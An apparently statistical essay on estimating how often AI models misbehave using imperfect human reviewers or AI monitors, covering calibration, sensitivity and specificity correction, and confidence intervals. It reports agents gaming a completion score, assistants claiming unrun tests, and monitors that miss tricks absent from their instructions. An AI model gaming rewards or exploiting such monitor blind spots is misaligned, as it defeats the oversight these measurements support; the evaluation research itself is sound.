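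Planted cases don't need a verdict, because whoever created them knows the answer. For *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a simulated office task in which an AI agent matches orders to delivery records and can see a completion score. The agent can raise the score dishonestly, for example by marking an order complete without doing the work. A program replays each episode to determine whether the agent did so.

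A reviewer's sensitivity to planted cases may be a poor guide to its sensitivity to real ones. Kezendirane gave an AI monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scripted examples of two known tricks, and it caught all ten. In the main test, which used episodes from a real agent that nobody had told to cheat, it caught nine of 14 attempts. It caught none of 30 scripted examples of a third trick that the monitor's instructions did not mention, although it usually described the agent's actions correctly. Planted cases measure sensitivity only to the kinds of misbehavior that their designer thought of.

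Planted cases can also be easy to spot for reasons unrelated to the behavior. If evaluators generate dishonest conversations with one model and honest ones with another, a reviewer could tell them apart by writing style. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes testing for this with crude predictors that use only superficial features. If these agree well with the labels, a high score on that dataset does not show that a reviewer can recognize the behavior. Someone should also read the planted cases. When three software engineers reviewed AI-generated examples of cheating for *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), they rejected about a fifth.

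For some kinds of misbehavior, nobody may know the right label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A model told to play a deceptive character may just be following instructions in a piece of fiction. A prompt may change what the model believes, making its false statement honest. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a reflex rather than a plan to mislead her. Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by asking about something they can check, such as whether the assistant claimed to have run tests that do not appear in its logs.

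### When the reference labels are wrong

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if evaluators treat a human label as the truth, the error rates they measure describe how often the judge agrees with that human. This makes the judge look better or worse depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the human.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which one patient in five is ill. The reference test detects half of the ill patients and never gives a false positive. The new test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If the two tests err independently, the new test's measured sensitivity is still 80%, but its measured specificity falls to 82%, because ill patients whom it detects and the reference misses are counted as false positives. If both tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation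 of 0.4, the measured sensitivity rises to 96%.

*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* shows that when positives are rare, mistaken reference labels distort sensitivity more than specificity. Suppose experts label 10,000 random conversations from the example. They recognize all ten real cases but also mistake one clean conversation in a thousand for misbehavior, which adds about ten false positives to the reference labels. Reviewers flag 80% of the real cases and 1% of the mislabeled clean ones, so their measured sensitivity is only about 40%, and the corrected rate is 0.2% instead of the true 0.1%.

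Mistakes among the verified negatives can distort the corrected rate more. If five of the 1,000 negatives contain misbehavior that the experts overlooked, and reviewers correctly flag four of them, the measured false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 1.4%. That is higher than the observed rate of 1.08%, so the corrected rate is negative. Five mistakes are unlikely in a random draw, since 1,000 conversations from this traffic contain only about one real case of misbehavior. They could easily occur, though, if the evaluator picked suspicious-looking conversations as negatives.

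If the experts' own sensitivity and specificity are known, evaluators can correct for their mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* does so with two equations. Write Se_H and Sp_H for the human experts' sensitivity and specificity, and let θ be the true rate in the calibration sample, drawn at random:

share flagged by the judge and called positive by the human = Se_H·Se·θ + (1 − Sp_H)(1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

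share flagged by the judge and called negative by the human = (1 − Se_H)·Se·θ + Sp_H(1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

The two unknowns are Se·θ, the share of cases the judge flags correctly, and (1 − Sp)(1 − θ), the share it flags falsely. The equations have a unique solution unless the humans label cases with and without misbehavior positive at the same rate. They also assume that the humans and the judge err independently given the true label, and the typhoid example shows that this assumption is important. Someone must also have measured the humans' error rates, presumably against an even better reference.

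### Clean conversations that resemble clean traffic

Reviewers seldom flag a recipe as a lie, but they are much more likely to flag an honest mistake, such as an assistant saying its code works when it has overlooked a bug. Specificity is an average over all kinds of clean conversation, so it depends on how many of each kind the sample contains, a dependence doctors call the *spectrum effect*.

Suppose that 10% of the clean conversations in the running example are borderline. Reviewers flag 9.1% of the borderline ones and 0.1% of the rest, which gives the overall false-positive rate of 1%. If the calibration sample contains a different share of borderline conversations, the correction goes wrong, even though every reference label is right:

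| Borderline share of verified negatives | Measured false-positive rate | Corrected rate (truth: 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 1.23% |
| 8% | 0.82% | 0.33% |
| 10% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| 15% | 1.45% | −0.47% |
| 50% | 4.60% | −4.7% |

The negatives used to measure specificity should have nearly the same share of borderline conversations as the negatives in the data being corrected. Too few borderline conversations overstate specificity and leave false flags in the corrected rate, while too many understate it and make the correction subtract correct flags. With 8% borderline conversations instead of 10%, the corrected rate is more than three times too high.

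Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, imagine a family doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. In one study, which took infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and healthy ones from an orthopedic clinic, the test had a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%. Another study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients are infected, a positive result would be right 78% of the time using the first study's figures and 50% using the second's. The difference between the two studies' figures would matter far more for estimating a low rate. If 1% of people were infected and the second study's figures were correct, 8.6% of people would test positive, and a correction using the first study's figures would give an infection rate of 6%.

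Kezendirane's experiment shows the same effect in an AI monitor. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged none of 35 scripted clean episodes, 25 of which contained honest mistakes. Given the same instructions and kind of evidence, it flagged 10 of 35 episodes in which a real agent had honestly failed. An evaluator who relied on the scripts would have estimated its specificity at 100%, but on real failures it was 71%.

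The safest source of verified negatives is a random draw from the traffic. This is easier when the misbehavior is rare, because nearly every conversation drawn is clean and experts only have to remove the occasional real case. Positives usually have to come from somewhere else, but an error in sensitivity distorts the corrected rate much less than an error in specificity does. If the negatives must come from a collection whose mix of conversations differs from the traffic's, the evaluator can measure the false-positive rate for each kind of conversation and weight it by that kind's share of the traffic, but only if those shares are known.

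### Matching the unit, the setup and the model

An error rate for single turns does not apply to whole conversations. If a reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of clean turns and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one turn in about 1% of clean ten-turn conversations. An analyst who counted flagged conversations but used the turn-level specificity of 99.9% would get a corrected rate of 1.23% in the running example, the same twelvefold error as in the top row of the table. The true rate also depends on the unit. If every ten-turn conversation contained one dishonest turn, the rate would be 10% by turn and 100% by conversation.

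Reviewers must also have the same instructions and information in the calibration as in the real review. When Kezendirane changed only the wording of the Llama monitor's prompt, the number of honest failures it flagged went from 0 to 20 out of 35. In another test, the monitor saw a full record of the agent's actions and flagged none of 25 honest episodes that resembled one of the tricks. It flagged 15 when Kezendirane added a summary of how each action had changed the state of the task.

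Error rates can also differ between the AI models under review, as in the biology comparison that reversed the order of two models. Fiedler also tested Gemma 4 31B as a judge in that comparison and found that J was 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.18 for those of Gemma 3, an older model in the judge's own family. Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero, but a correction that uses the same error rates for both models can still be wrong when it could. On mathematics questions, the confidence intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges. Yet when Mistral Large was the judge, such a correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval entirely below zero, when it was really ahead by 0.3.

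### Why precision cannot stand in for specificity

Machine learning researchers usually report precision and recall. Recall is sensitivity, but converting precision into specificity requires another number: π, the share of positives in the calibration sample. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

1 − Sp = Se × π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision

In the running example, π is 50/1,050 and 80% of the calibration flags are correct, so the false-positive rate is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.25, or 1%. If half the sample had been positive, the same precision and recall would have given a false-positive rate of 20%.

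*Refusing the Impossible* reports enough data to estimate its judge's false-positive rate. The judge had a recall of 93% and a precision of 89% on the 138 responses, and the judge and the researchers both identified 42 responses as containing invented code. These figures imply that about 45 responses contained invented code and that the judge flagged about 47. The judge therefore wrongly flagged about five of the 93 clean responses, a false-positive rate of around 5%.

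The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, does not give enough information to correct its reported deception rates for the monitor's errors. The monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, and looks for signs of deception. In conversations representative of real use, it flagged about 4.8% of responses by OpenAI's earlier model o3 and 2.1% of those by gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84% on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. The card does not report the dataset's size or what share of it was deceptive. The units also don't match, because the flag rates count responses and the card describes the validation data as conversations.

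What the true rates were depends on which figure carries over from the dataset to real use. Suppose first that precision does. Correct flags are then 81% of all flags, and dividing by recall adds the missed cases:

θ = precision × p / Se

This gives a true rate of 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking. But it also implies that the monitor wrongly flagged 0.96% of o3's clean responses and only 0.41% of gpt-5-thinking's. The card gives no reason to think the monitor's false positive rate was more than twice as high for o3.

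If instead the false-positive rate was 0.96% for both models, the Rogan–Gladen estimate for gpt-5-thinking is 1.4%, and only about 55% of the flags raised against that model were correct. Deception would then have fallen by 70% between the two models, rather than 56%.

Both calculations assume that the monitor's precision on o3's traffic was 81%. The false-positive rate on the dataset itself depends on the undisclosed mix. If that rate applied to real traffic, the true rates would be:

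| Deceptive share of the dataset | Implied false-positive rate | True rate, o3 | True rate, gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 3.2% | −0.1% |
| 20% | 4.9% | −0.2% | −3.6% |
| 50% | 19.7% | −23% | −27% |

If more than about 10% of the dataset was deceptive, the implied false-positive rate is higher than the entire observed rate for gpt-5-thinking, which is impossible for a monitor that does better than chance. The dataset's clean conversations would then have to differ from ordinary ones, perhaps by being harder to judge, and its error rates could not be used to correct the published figures. This is a real possibility because validation sets often contain far more than 10% positives. Counting the clean examples in the dataset, and how many of them the monitor flagged, would show which row applies.

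### How the share of positives changes human reviewers

People adjust to how often positives appear, so an evaluator can measure the wrong error rates even with the right labels, unit and kinds of clean conversation. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reports a field experiment on this effect with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. They had to identify blasts, a cancerous type of white blood cell.

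Two-thirds of the images were unlabeled, like those a client would want classified, and users received no feedback on them. The other third had known answers, which users saw after each response, and their responses to these images determined their place on the leaderboard. The researchers randomly divided users into four groups. In every group, 20% of the unlabeled images showed blasts. For two groups, 20% of the feedback images also showed blasts, and for the other two, 50% did. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other estimated a probability.

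When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, individual users missed 35% to 40% of the blasts among the unlabeled images and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the other cells. When blasts made up 50%, users missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer together. The share of blasts among the unlabeled images stayed the same, so the share across all the images users saw rose only from 20% to 30%, but this was enough to change both their sensitivity and their specificity.

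Majority votes do not reliably remove this bias. The same paper reanalyzes a laboratory study in which students classified similar images after learning what share were blasts. When that share was 10%, individual students missed 51% of the blasts, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. When the typical panel member is more likely to miss a case than to catch it, adding members makes the majority vote more likely to miss it.

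Reviewers' error rates on an enriched calibration sample may therefore not apply to ordinary traffic. In the running example, 4.8% of the calibration conversations are positive, compared with 0.1% of the traffic. If reviewers are less inclined to flag conversations in the traffic, their sensitivity might fall from 80% to 60% and their false-positive rate from 1% to 0.5%. They would then flag 0.56% of conversations, and a correction that used the calibration figures would give a true rate of about −0.56%. These shifts are invented, but they are in the same direction as those in the experiments, which did not test positives as rare as one in a thousand.

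An AI judge that reads each conversation separately cannot adapt in this way, because it has no information about the others. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the share of positives in the calibration sample for one such judge, GPT-4o mini, and the correction still worked, as it had in the simulation by Lee and colleagues. A judge that receives many conversations in one prompt might be less stable.

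For human reviewers, the field experiment's researchers recommend keeping one set of known cases with many positives for training and feedback, and another with the same share of positives as real traffic for measuring error rates. At a true rate of 0.1%, the measuring set would need 50,000 conversations to include 50 positives. A compromise that takes less reviewing is to scatter 50 known positives among the 10,000 conversations under review, without telling reviewers which they are or giving feedback on them. This would raise the share of positives that reviewers see from 0.1% to 0.6%, still far below the 4.8% in the separate calibration sample. The evaluator would exclude the planted cases when calculating the observed rate.

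## How uncertain a corrected rate is

Error rates estimated from a calibration sample are subject to chance, even if the sample matches the traffic perfectly. In the running example, the false-positive rate of 1% comes from ten mistaken flags among 1,000 verified negatives, and a different 1,000 could easily have produced seven or 13. With 108 flags in the traffic, seven mistakes would give a corrected rate of 0.48% and 13 would give −0.28%, while the true rate is 0.1%. An interval around the corrected rate has to allow for chance in both the calibration sample and the evaluator's sample of conversations from the traffic.

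### Deriving the variance

The Rogan–Gladen estimate combines three measured proportions: the observed rate p, the specificity Sp and the sensitivity Se. A proportion x measured on N independent cases has variance x(1 − x)/N. The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance.

The *delta method* works out how errors in the three proportions affect the result. It treats the correction formula as a straight line in each input, which is nearly true for small errors. An error in one input then changes the result by that error times the slope. Differentiating θ = (p + Sp − 1)/J gives these slopes:

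- for the observed rate, 1/J
- for specificity, (1 − θ)/J
- for sensitivity, −θ/J

Specificity appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so its derivative needs the quotient rule, which gives [J − (p + Sp − 1)]/J². Since p + Sp − 1 equals J·θ, this simplifies to (1 − θ)/J.

If the traffic, the verified positives and the verified negatives are independent samples, the variance of the result is the sum of the three variances, each multiplied by the square of its slope:

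variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m1] / J²

Rosin and colleagues trace this variance to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper. Lee and colleagues derive it again for AI judges. In practice, the evaluator calculates it from the measured values because the true ones are unknown.

The first term is the uncertainty from reviewing only n conversations. The second comes from measuring specificity on only m0 verified negatives, and the third from measuring sensitivity on m1 verified positives. When the behavior is rare, the second term's weight, (1 − θ)², is close to 1 and the third term's weight, θ², is close to zero. Dividing by J² magnifies all three terms when reviewers are poor at telling real cases from clean ones.

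In the running example, the terms before the division are:

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Value (millionths) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.01079 × 0.98921 / 10,000 | 1.07 | 9.7% |
| Specificity | 0.999² × 0.99 × 0.01 / 1,000 | 9.88 | 90.2% |
| Sensitivity | 0.001² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 | 0.003 | 0.03% |

The variance terms add up to 10.95 millionths. Dividing by J², which is 0.624, gives 17.5 millionths. The square root is 0.0042, so the standard error is about 0.42 percentage points, for a true rate of 0.1%. A 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors each way, would run from about −0.7% to 0.9%. An evaluator with this result could not distinguish a model that never misbehaves from one that misbehaves 0.9% of the time, which is nine times this model's true rate.

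Reviewing an unlimited number of conversations would reduce the standard error only from 0.42 to 0.40 points. More verified positives would make no visible difference, but ten times as many verified negatives would reduce the standard error to 0.18 points.

A small calibration sample can make the corrected rate less accurate than the uncorrected one. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner, which found that correction can increase the mean squared error. By the variance formula, this would happen in the running example with fewer than about 170 verified negatives.

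### How many verified negatives are enough

Suppose the evaluator wants a standard error of 0.05 points, half the true rate, so that a 95% interval around 0.1% would just exclude zero. With unlimited traffic the first term disappears, and the third is small enough to ignore. Solving for the number of verified negatives gives

m0 = (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp) / (J²·s²)

where s is the standard error the evaluator wants. With s = 0.0005, the answer is about 63,000.

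The table below repeats the calculation for other true rates, always with a sensitivity of 80% and a standard error of half the true rate:

| True rate | Verified negatives, specificity 99% | Verified negatives, specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 63,000 | 6,200 |
| 0.01% | 6.3 million | 630,000 |

Each tenfold fall in the true rate requires about a hundred times as many labels, because the standard error has to shrink tenfold and the formula squares it. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold reduces the number of labels needed only tenfold. Improving the reviewer is still more practical than adding labels, since rewriting an AI judge's instructions usually takes less work than labeling another 57,000 conversations.

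Experts would have to read about 63,000 random conversations to collect 63,000 verified negatives from the traffic, and they would find about 63 real cases along the way. Counting those cases would estimate the true rate with a standard error of 0.013 points, a quarter of the corrected rate's standard error. For a standard error of 0.05 points, they would need to read only about 4,000 conversations, and they would not need the reviewers.

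Lee and colleagues work out when this happens in general. They compare using human labels to calibrate a judge, which then labels unlimited traffic, with using the same number of human labels on a random sample directly. By their condition, for reviewers like those in the example, the correction is better than direct labeling only if the true rate is between about 2% and 74%. They tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and none was accurate enough to make the correction better. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

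The argument for the correction is stronger if one calibration sample can be used for many reviews. Experts label the sample once, and the evaluator can then apply the reviewer error rates estimated from it to next month's traffic or to another model. This saves labels only if those error rates stay the same.

The table's entry of 60 is much too low. Reviewers with a specificity of 99.9% would usually flag none of 60 clean conversations, and the variance formula is unreliable when reviewers make no mistakes in the calibration sample.

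### The rule of three

If reviewers flag none of the verified negatives, their measured specificity is 100%. Sp(1 − Sp) is then zero, so the second term of the variance is also zero, as if the evaluator knew the specificity exactly.

To see how much uncertainty remains, suppose the real false-positive rate is f. The probability that reviewers pass m clean units without a single mistake is (1 − f)^m. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out any f that would make this probability less than 5%. The largest value left is

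f = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

Statisticians call this result the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If reviewers flag none of 300 clean conversations, their false-positive rate could still be close to 1%, because reviewers with a 1% rate would flag none of the 300 about one time in 20.

In the running example, judging 300 negatives without a mistake would add almost nothing, because the observed rate of 1.08% already puts about the same upper limit on the false-positive rate. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean conversations judged without a mistake, and reviewers whose real false-positive rate was 0.1% would manage that only one time in 20.

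The rule accounts for chance, but not for a calibration sample that differs from the real cases. Kezendirane's Llama monitor flagged none of 35 scripted clean episodes, which puts the upper limit on its false-positive rate at about 8%, but it flagged 29% of real honest failures.

### Four ways to build an interval

The simplest interval assumes that sensitivity and specificity are known, so it includes only the variance from sampling traffic. The delta method also includes the variance from estimating sensitivity and specificity.

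The *bootstrap* uses simulation instead of algebra. A computer treats the measured proportions as the true ones, draws new counts for the traffic and both calibration samples, and calculates a corrected rate. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the corrected rates is the interval.

Lang and Reiczigel published another method in 2014, which Lee and colleagues adopt for AI judges. It adds one imaginary flagged case and one imaginary passed case to each calibration sample, and about two of each to the traffic, then applies the delta method. It also shifts the center of the interval slightly. With 990 correct passes out of 1,000, specificity becomes 991/1,002. With 300 out of 300, it becomes 301/302, so the estimated uncertainty about specificity is never zero.

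Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, use a national COVID-19 survey in Spain to show what happens when analysts ignore uncertainty about the test. About 5% of the 61,075 participants had positive results on a rapid antibody test. The test's measured sensitivity was 82.1%, with a range of 69.6% to 91.1%, and its measured specificity was 100%, with a range of 96.5% to 100%. Calibration samples of about 56 infected and 104 uninfected people, with no false positives, would give those ranges. With samples of that size, the methods produce these 95% intervals:

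| Method | AI example (truth 0.1%) | Spanish survey |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.9% to 1.3% | 4.8% to 5.2% |
| Error rates treated as known | −0.2% to 0.4% | 5.9% to 6.3% |
| Delta method | −0.7% to 0.9% | 5.3% to 6.9% |
| Bootstrap | −0.8% to 0.9% | 5.5% to 7.0% |
| Lang and Reiczigel | −0.9% to 0.9% | 2.8% to 7.4% |

The first two intervals for Spain are both narrow and don't overlap, so at least one of them must miss the true rate. Izbicki and colleagues found that a Bayesian interval, which allows for uncertainty in the error rates, was much wider than either and included rates that would mean very different stages of the epidemic. If the specificity were 96.5%, for instance, the corrected rate would be only 1.9%.

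In the AI example, the three methods that allow for calibration uncertainty nearly agree. They disagree for Spain because the calibration sample contained no false positives. The delta method therefore treats the uncertainty about specificity as zero. So does the bootstrap, because a simulation that starts from a specificity of 100% never produces a false positive. Only Lang and Reiczigel's method allows for a specificity below 100%.

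### When 95% intervals miss too often

A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated studies, and the share of studies in which it actually does is its *coverage*. Delta-method and bootstrap intervals both have coverage below 95% when the calibration sample contains only a few false flags.

*Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues, 2021) examines a disputed antibody survey of Santa Clara County, California, from April 2020. Fifty of about 3,300 volunteers tested positive, as did two of 401 blood samples from before the pandemic. In 100,000 simulated surveys with those sample sizes and error rates, delta-method intervals contained the true rate 90.4% of the time and bootstrap intervals 89.5%. Rosin and colleagues found delta-method coverage of 90% to 91% in simulations with a true rate of 1%, a specificity of 99% and 250 verified negatives.

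DiCiccio and colleagues recommend *test inversion*. For each possible true rate, the analyst tests whether the data would be too surprising if that rate were correct, and the interval consists of all the rates the test does not reject. In their simulations, most versions of the method had coverage within two percentage points of 95%, and the intervals were about as long as the delta method's. For the real survey, the delta method's interval for the infection rate ran from 0.3% to 2.2%, while the intervals from test inversion started at zero.

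Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) developed a more cautious version in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*. It tries a fine grid of error rates compatible with the calibration data, and keeps a true rate in the interval if at least one of those error rates makes the data unsurprising. Two of the researchers had worked on the Santa Clara survey. With slightly different calibration counts (three false positives among 371 negatives), their interval for the unweighted infection rate ran from 0% to 2.1%. The survey team then gathered more negatives, bringing the total to 16 false positives among 3,324, and the interval narrowed to between 0.7% and 1.9%. With the larger sample, the delta method and the bootstrap gave almost the same interval, and in simulations with 3,324 negatives their coverage was close to 95%.

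The improvement depends on treating the extra negatives, which came from several sources, as one sample. DiCiccio and colleagues cite critics who questioned combining them. Cai and colleagues pooled the sources for illustration, after other ways of combining them gave reasonably similar results. If the false-positive rate differs between sources, the pooled interval is too narrow.

Conversations may also not be independent. If one user sends the same odd request 200 times, the reviewers may make the same mistake 200 times, and p(1 − p)/n will understate the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* deals with a similar problem because it compares many pairs of comments on the same scientific papers. Its bootstrap resamples the 82 papers instead of the individual pairs. It also draws new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which were estimated from 70 positives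 and 94 negatives. An evaluator of AI conversations could resample users in the same way.

### Intervals for AI judges

Lee and colleagues tested Lang and Reiczigel's interval on a simulated judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. Each simulated study had 1,000 items to judge and 200 calibration labels, half of them positive. They ran 10,000 studies at each of 21 true rates between 0% and 100%. The interval contained the true rate in close to 95% of studies at every rate tested, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few of those rates.

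That result is less reassuring when misbehavior is rare. A judge that wrongly flags 30% of clean items makes about 30 mistakes on 100 verified negatives, so its false-positive rate can be estimated from the calibration sample with fairly small relative error. Estimating a misbehavior rate of 0.1% with a good judge is more like the simulations with few false flags, where the delta method and the bootstrap failed.

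The method was also tested on real votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1-mini judged which of two answers was better, and a random tenth of the human votes served as the calibration sample. Over 100 random splits, the intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals spanned 18 to 27 percentage points, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

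With a good judge, the noise from calibration can outweigh the bias it removes. When GPT-4.1 was the judge, its uncorrected verdicts ranked all six models correctly in 86% of the splits, compared with 46% after correction. Raising the calibration share to 40% reversed the result, and the ranking was correct in 75% of the splits with the correction and 61% without it. With Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker judge, the uncorrected verdicts never ranked the models correctly, while the corrected ones did in 37% of the splits.

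### Dividing labels between positives and negatives

An evaluator who can afford a fixed number of calibration labels has to decide how many should be positives. Lee and colleagues show that if sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, the interval is shortest when

m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1)·√[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

They suggest starting with a pilot of about ten positives and ten negatives to estimate the two error rates, then dividing the remaining labels to reach this ratio. In their simulations, this gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

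For the running example, the formula gives about 20 negatives per positive, almost exactly the ratio of the 1,000 negatives and 50 positives already in use. Splitting the same 1,050 labels equally would raise the standard error from 0.42 to 0.56 percentage points.

The approximation is poor for rare behavior, though. It uses the observed rate where the exact calculation uses the true rate, and here the observed rate is nearly eleven times higher. Minimizing the variance directly gives

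m0/m1 = [(1 − θ)/θ]·√[Sp(1 − Sp) / (Se(1 − Se))]

which is about 250 to 1, or roughly four positives and 1,046 negatives. But moving from 50 positives to four would reduce the standard error only from 0.42 to 0.41 points, and four positives could not show whether the reviewers catch most of the misbehavior or hardly any. An evaluator should keep enough positives to check that sensitivity is well above zero and put the remaining labels into negatives.

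A pilot with ten negatives is also too small to measure a low false-positive rate well. Reviewers with a specificity of 99% would flag none of the ten about 90% of the time. The method adds one imaginary mistake and one imaginary correct answer to each half of the pilot, so it would usually start from a false-positive rate of 8% when the true rate is 1%. For rare behavior, a pilot of several hundred negatives would be more useful.

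### Weak judges

The variance contains a factor of 1/J², so the standard error is proportional to 1/J. Correcting with a judge whose J is 0.1 magnifies input errors about eight times as much as correcting with the reviewers in the example, whose J is 0.79.

Fiedler found a judge that weak in the biology comparison. Mistral Large, judging answers by Gemma 3 12B, had an estimated J of 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The interval includes zero, so the judge may have done no better than chance. The corrected interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. Fiedler advises reporting J with its own confidence interval and, when J is low, weakening the claim instead of looking for an estimator that gives a more attractive answer.

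### Sharing one calibration sample between models

Sharing a calibration sample changes the uncertainty of a comparison dramatically, because the common false-positive rate cancels from the difference between models A and B. Fiedler applies the delta method to what remains. With n conversations from each model, the variance of the difference is approximately

V/(n·J²) + (p_A − p_B)²·[Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + Se(1 − Se)/m1] / J⁴

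If both models answer the same prompts, V is the variance of the difference between the reviewers' two labels for each prompt. If the conversations are unrelated, V is p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B). The second term has J⁴ in its denominator, but p_A − p_B is J times the true difference, so for a given true difference this term also grows as 1/J².

Suppose model A lies in 0.2% of conversations and model B in 0.1%, and reviewers read 10,000 unrelated conversations from each. The standard error of the difference is 0.19 percentage points, less than half the 0.42 points for model B's rate alone. Nearly all of the error in the difference comes from sampling the conversations, so reviewing more of them helps. Reviewing about 142,000 per model would reduce the standard error to 0.05 points without any new calibration labels, and is affordable if the reviewer is an AI.

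This precision is real only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models, and the variance formula cannot show whether they are. In one of Fiedler's simulations, model B was five percentage points more accurate than model A, and the judge's J was 0.3 for A. When J was also 0.3 for B, the shared correction removed the bias in the comparison. As J for B rose, the corrected comparison became steadily more biased. By the time J for B reached 0.6, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one, and its intervals contained the truth less often.

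Sharing error rates between models is meant to save labels, but testing whether the rates are equal uses up the saving. Experts would need to verify about 127,000 negatives from each model to measure the difference between two false-positive rates precisely enough for a standard error of 0.05 points in the corrected comparison. That is twice the 63,000 needed to estimate a single rate.

Fiedler's check for a difference in J takes less work, but it can miss a problem. On engineering questions, Gemma 3 was actually 1.2 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the gap was 9.3 points before correction, and the shared correction widened it to 20.8, with an interval from 12.2 to 31.9. The judge still passed the check because the interval for the difference in J, from −0.25 to 0.04, included zero.

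The difference in J was small partly because the judge's somewhat higher sensitivity for Gemma's answers offset its lower specificity, which was 64% for Gemma's answers and 80% for Qwen's. The interval for the difference in specificity, from −25 to −7 points, excluded zero. An evaluator who shares a calibration sample between models to study rare behavior should therefore compare the models' false-positive rates directly.

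## Corrected rates below zero

Suppose reviewers flag 108 of the 10,000 conversations in the running example. If they also wrongly flag ten of the 1,000 verified negatives in the calibration sample, the corrected rate of lying is 0.10%. If they wrongly flag eleven, it is −0.03%, although the true rate can't be negative. Even if the real false-positive rate were exactly 1%, reviewers would wrongly flag eleven or more of the verified negatives about 42% of the time by chance.

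### When the estimate turns negative

The numerator of the Rogan–Gladen estimate, p + Sp − 1, is the observed rate minus the estimated false-positive rate. As long as J is positive, the estimate is negative whenever

flags / n < mistaken flags / m0

Sensitivity appears only in the denominator, so it changes the size of a negative estimate but not its sign.

If the reviewers do better than chance, their real false-positive rate on the traffic cannot exceed the rate at which they flag it. A negative estimate therefore has one or more of three causes. The reviewed sample may by chance contain unusually few flags, the calibration sample may by chance contain unusually many mistaken flags, or the verified negatives may be easier to mistake for misbehavior than clean traffic is. Larger samples reduce the first two problems but not the third.

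Rosin and colleagues analyze an antibody survey in which the corrected rate is below zero. Between April and June 2020, 24 of 2,973 North Carolina patients without COVID-19 symptoms tested positive, or 0.81%. The same test had given three false positives among 277 blood samples from before the pandemic, or 1.08%. The formula gives −0.28% as the share of patients with antibodies, which Rosin and colleagues report as 0%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 1.00%. With two false positives instead of three, the estimate would have been 0.09%.

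### How often chance is enough

If the estimate is roughly normally distributed around the true rate θ with standard error s, then

probability of a negative estimate = Φ(−θ/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In the running example, the standard error is 0.42 percentage points and the true rate is 0.1%, so θ/s is 0.24 and the probability is about 41%. Working from the exact distributions of the counts gives about 38%.

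Most of the risk of a negative estimate comes from the calibration sample. If the evaluator knew the specificity exactly, chance in the 10,000 reviewed conversations would make the estimate negative 22% of the time. If the traffic sample were unlimited but the calibration sample stayed the same, the estimate would be negative 40% of the time. Even with unlimited traffic, reducing the risk to below 5% would take about 43,000 verified negatives.

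### Telling chance from a mismatch

An evaluator can check whether chance is a plausible explanation by dividing the gap between the two measured rates by its standard error. With f for the false-positive rate in the calibration sample:

z = (p − f) / √[p(1 − p)/n + f(1 − f)/m0]

Even if the true rate were zero, z would fall below −1.64 by chance only about one time in 20. For the North Carolina survey, z is −0.43, so chance could easily explain the result. In the running example, with 108 flags, the calibration sample would need at least 18 mistakes for z to fall below −1.64. An exact test is safer when the counts are very small.

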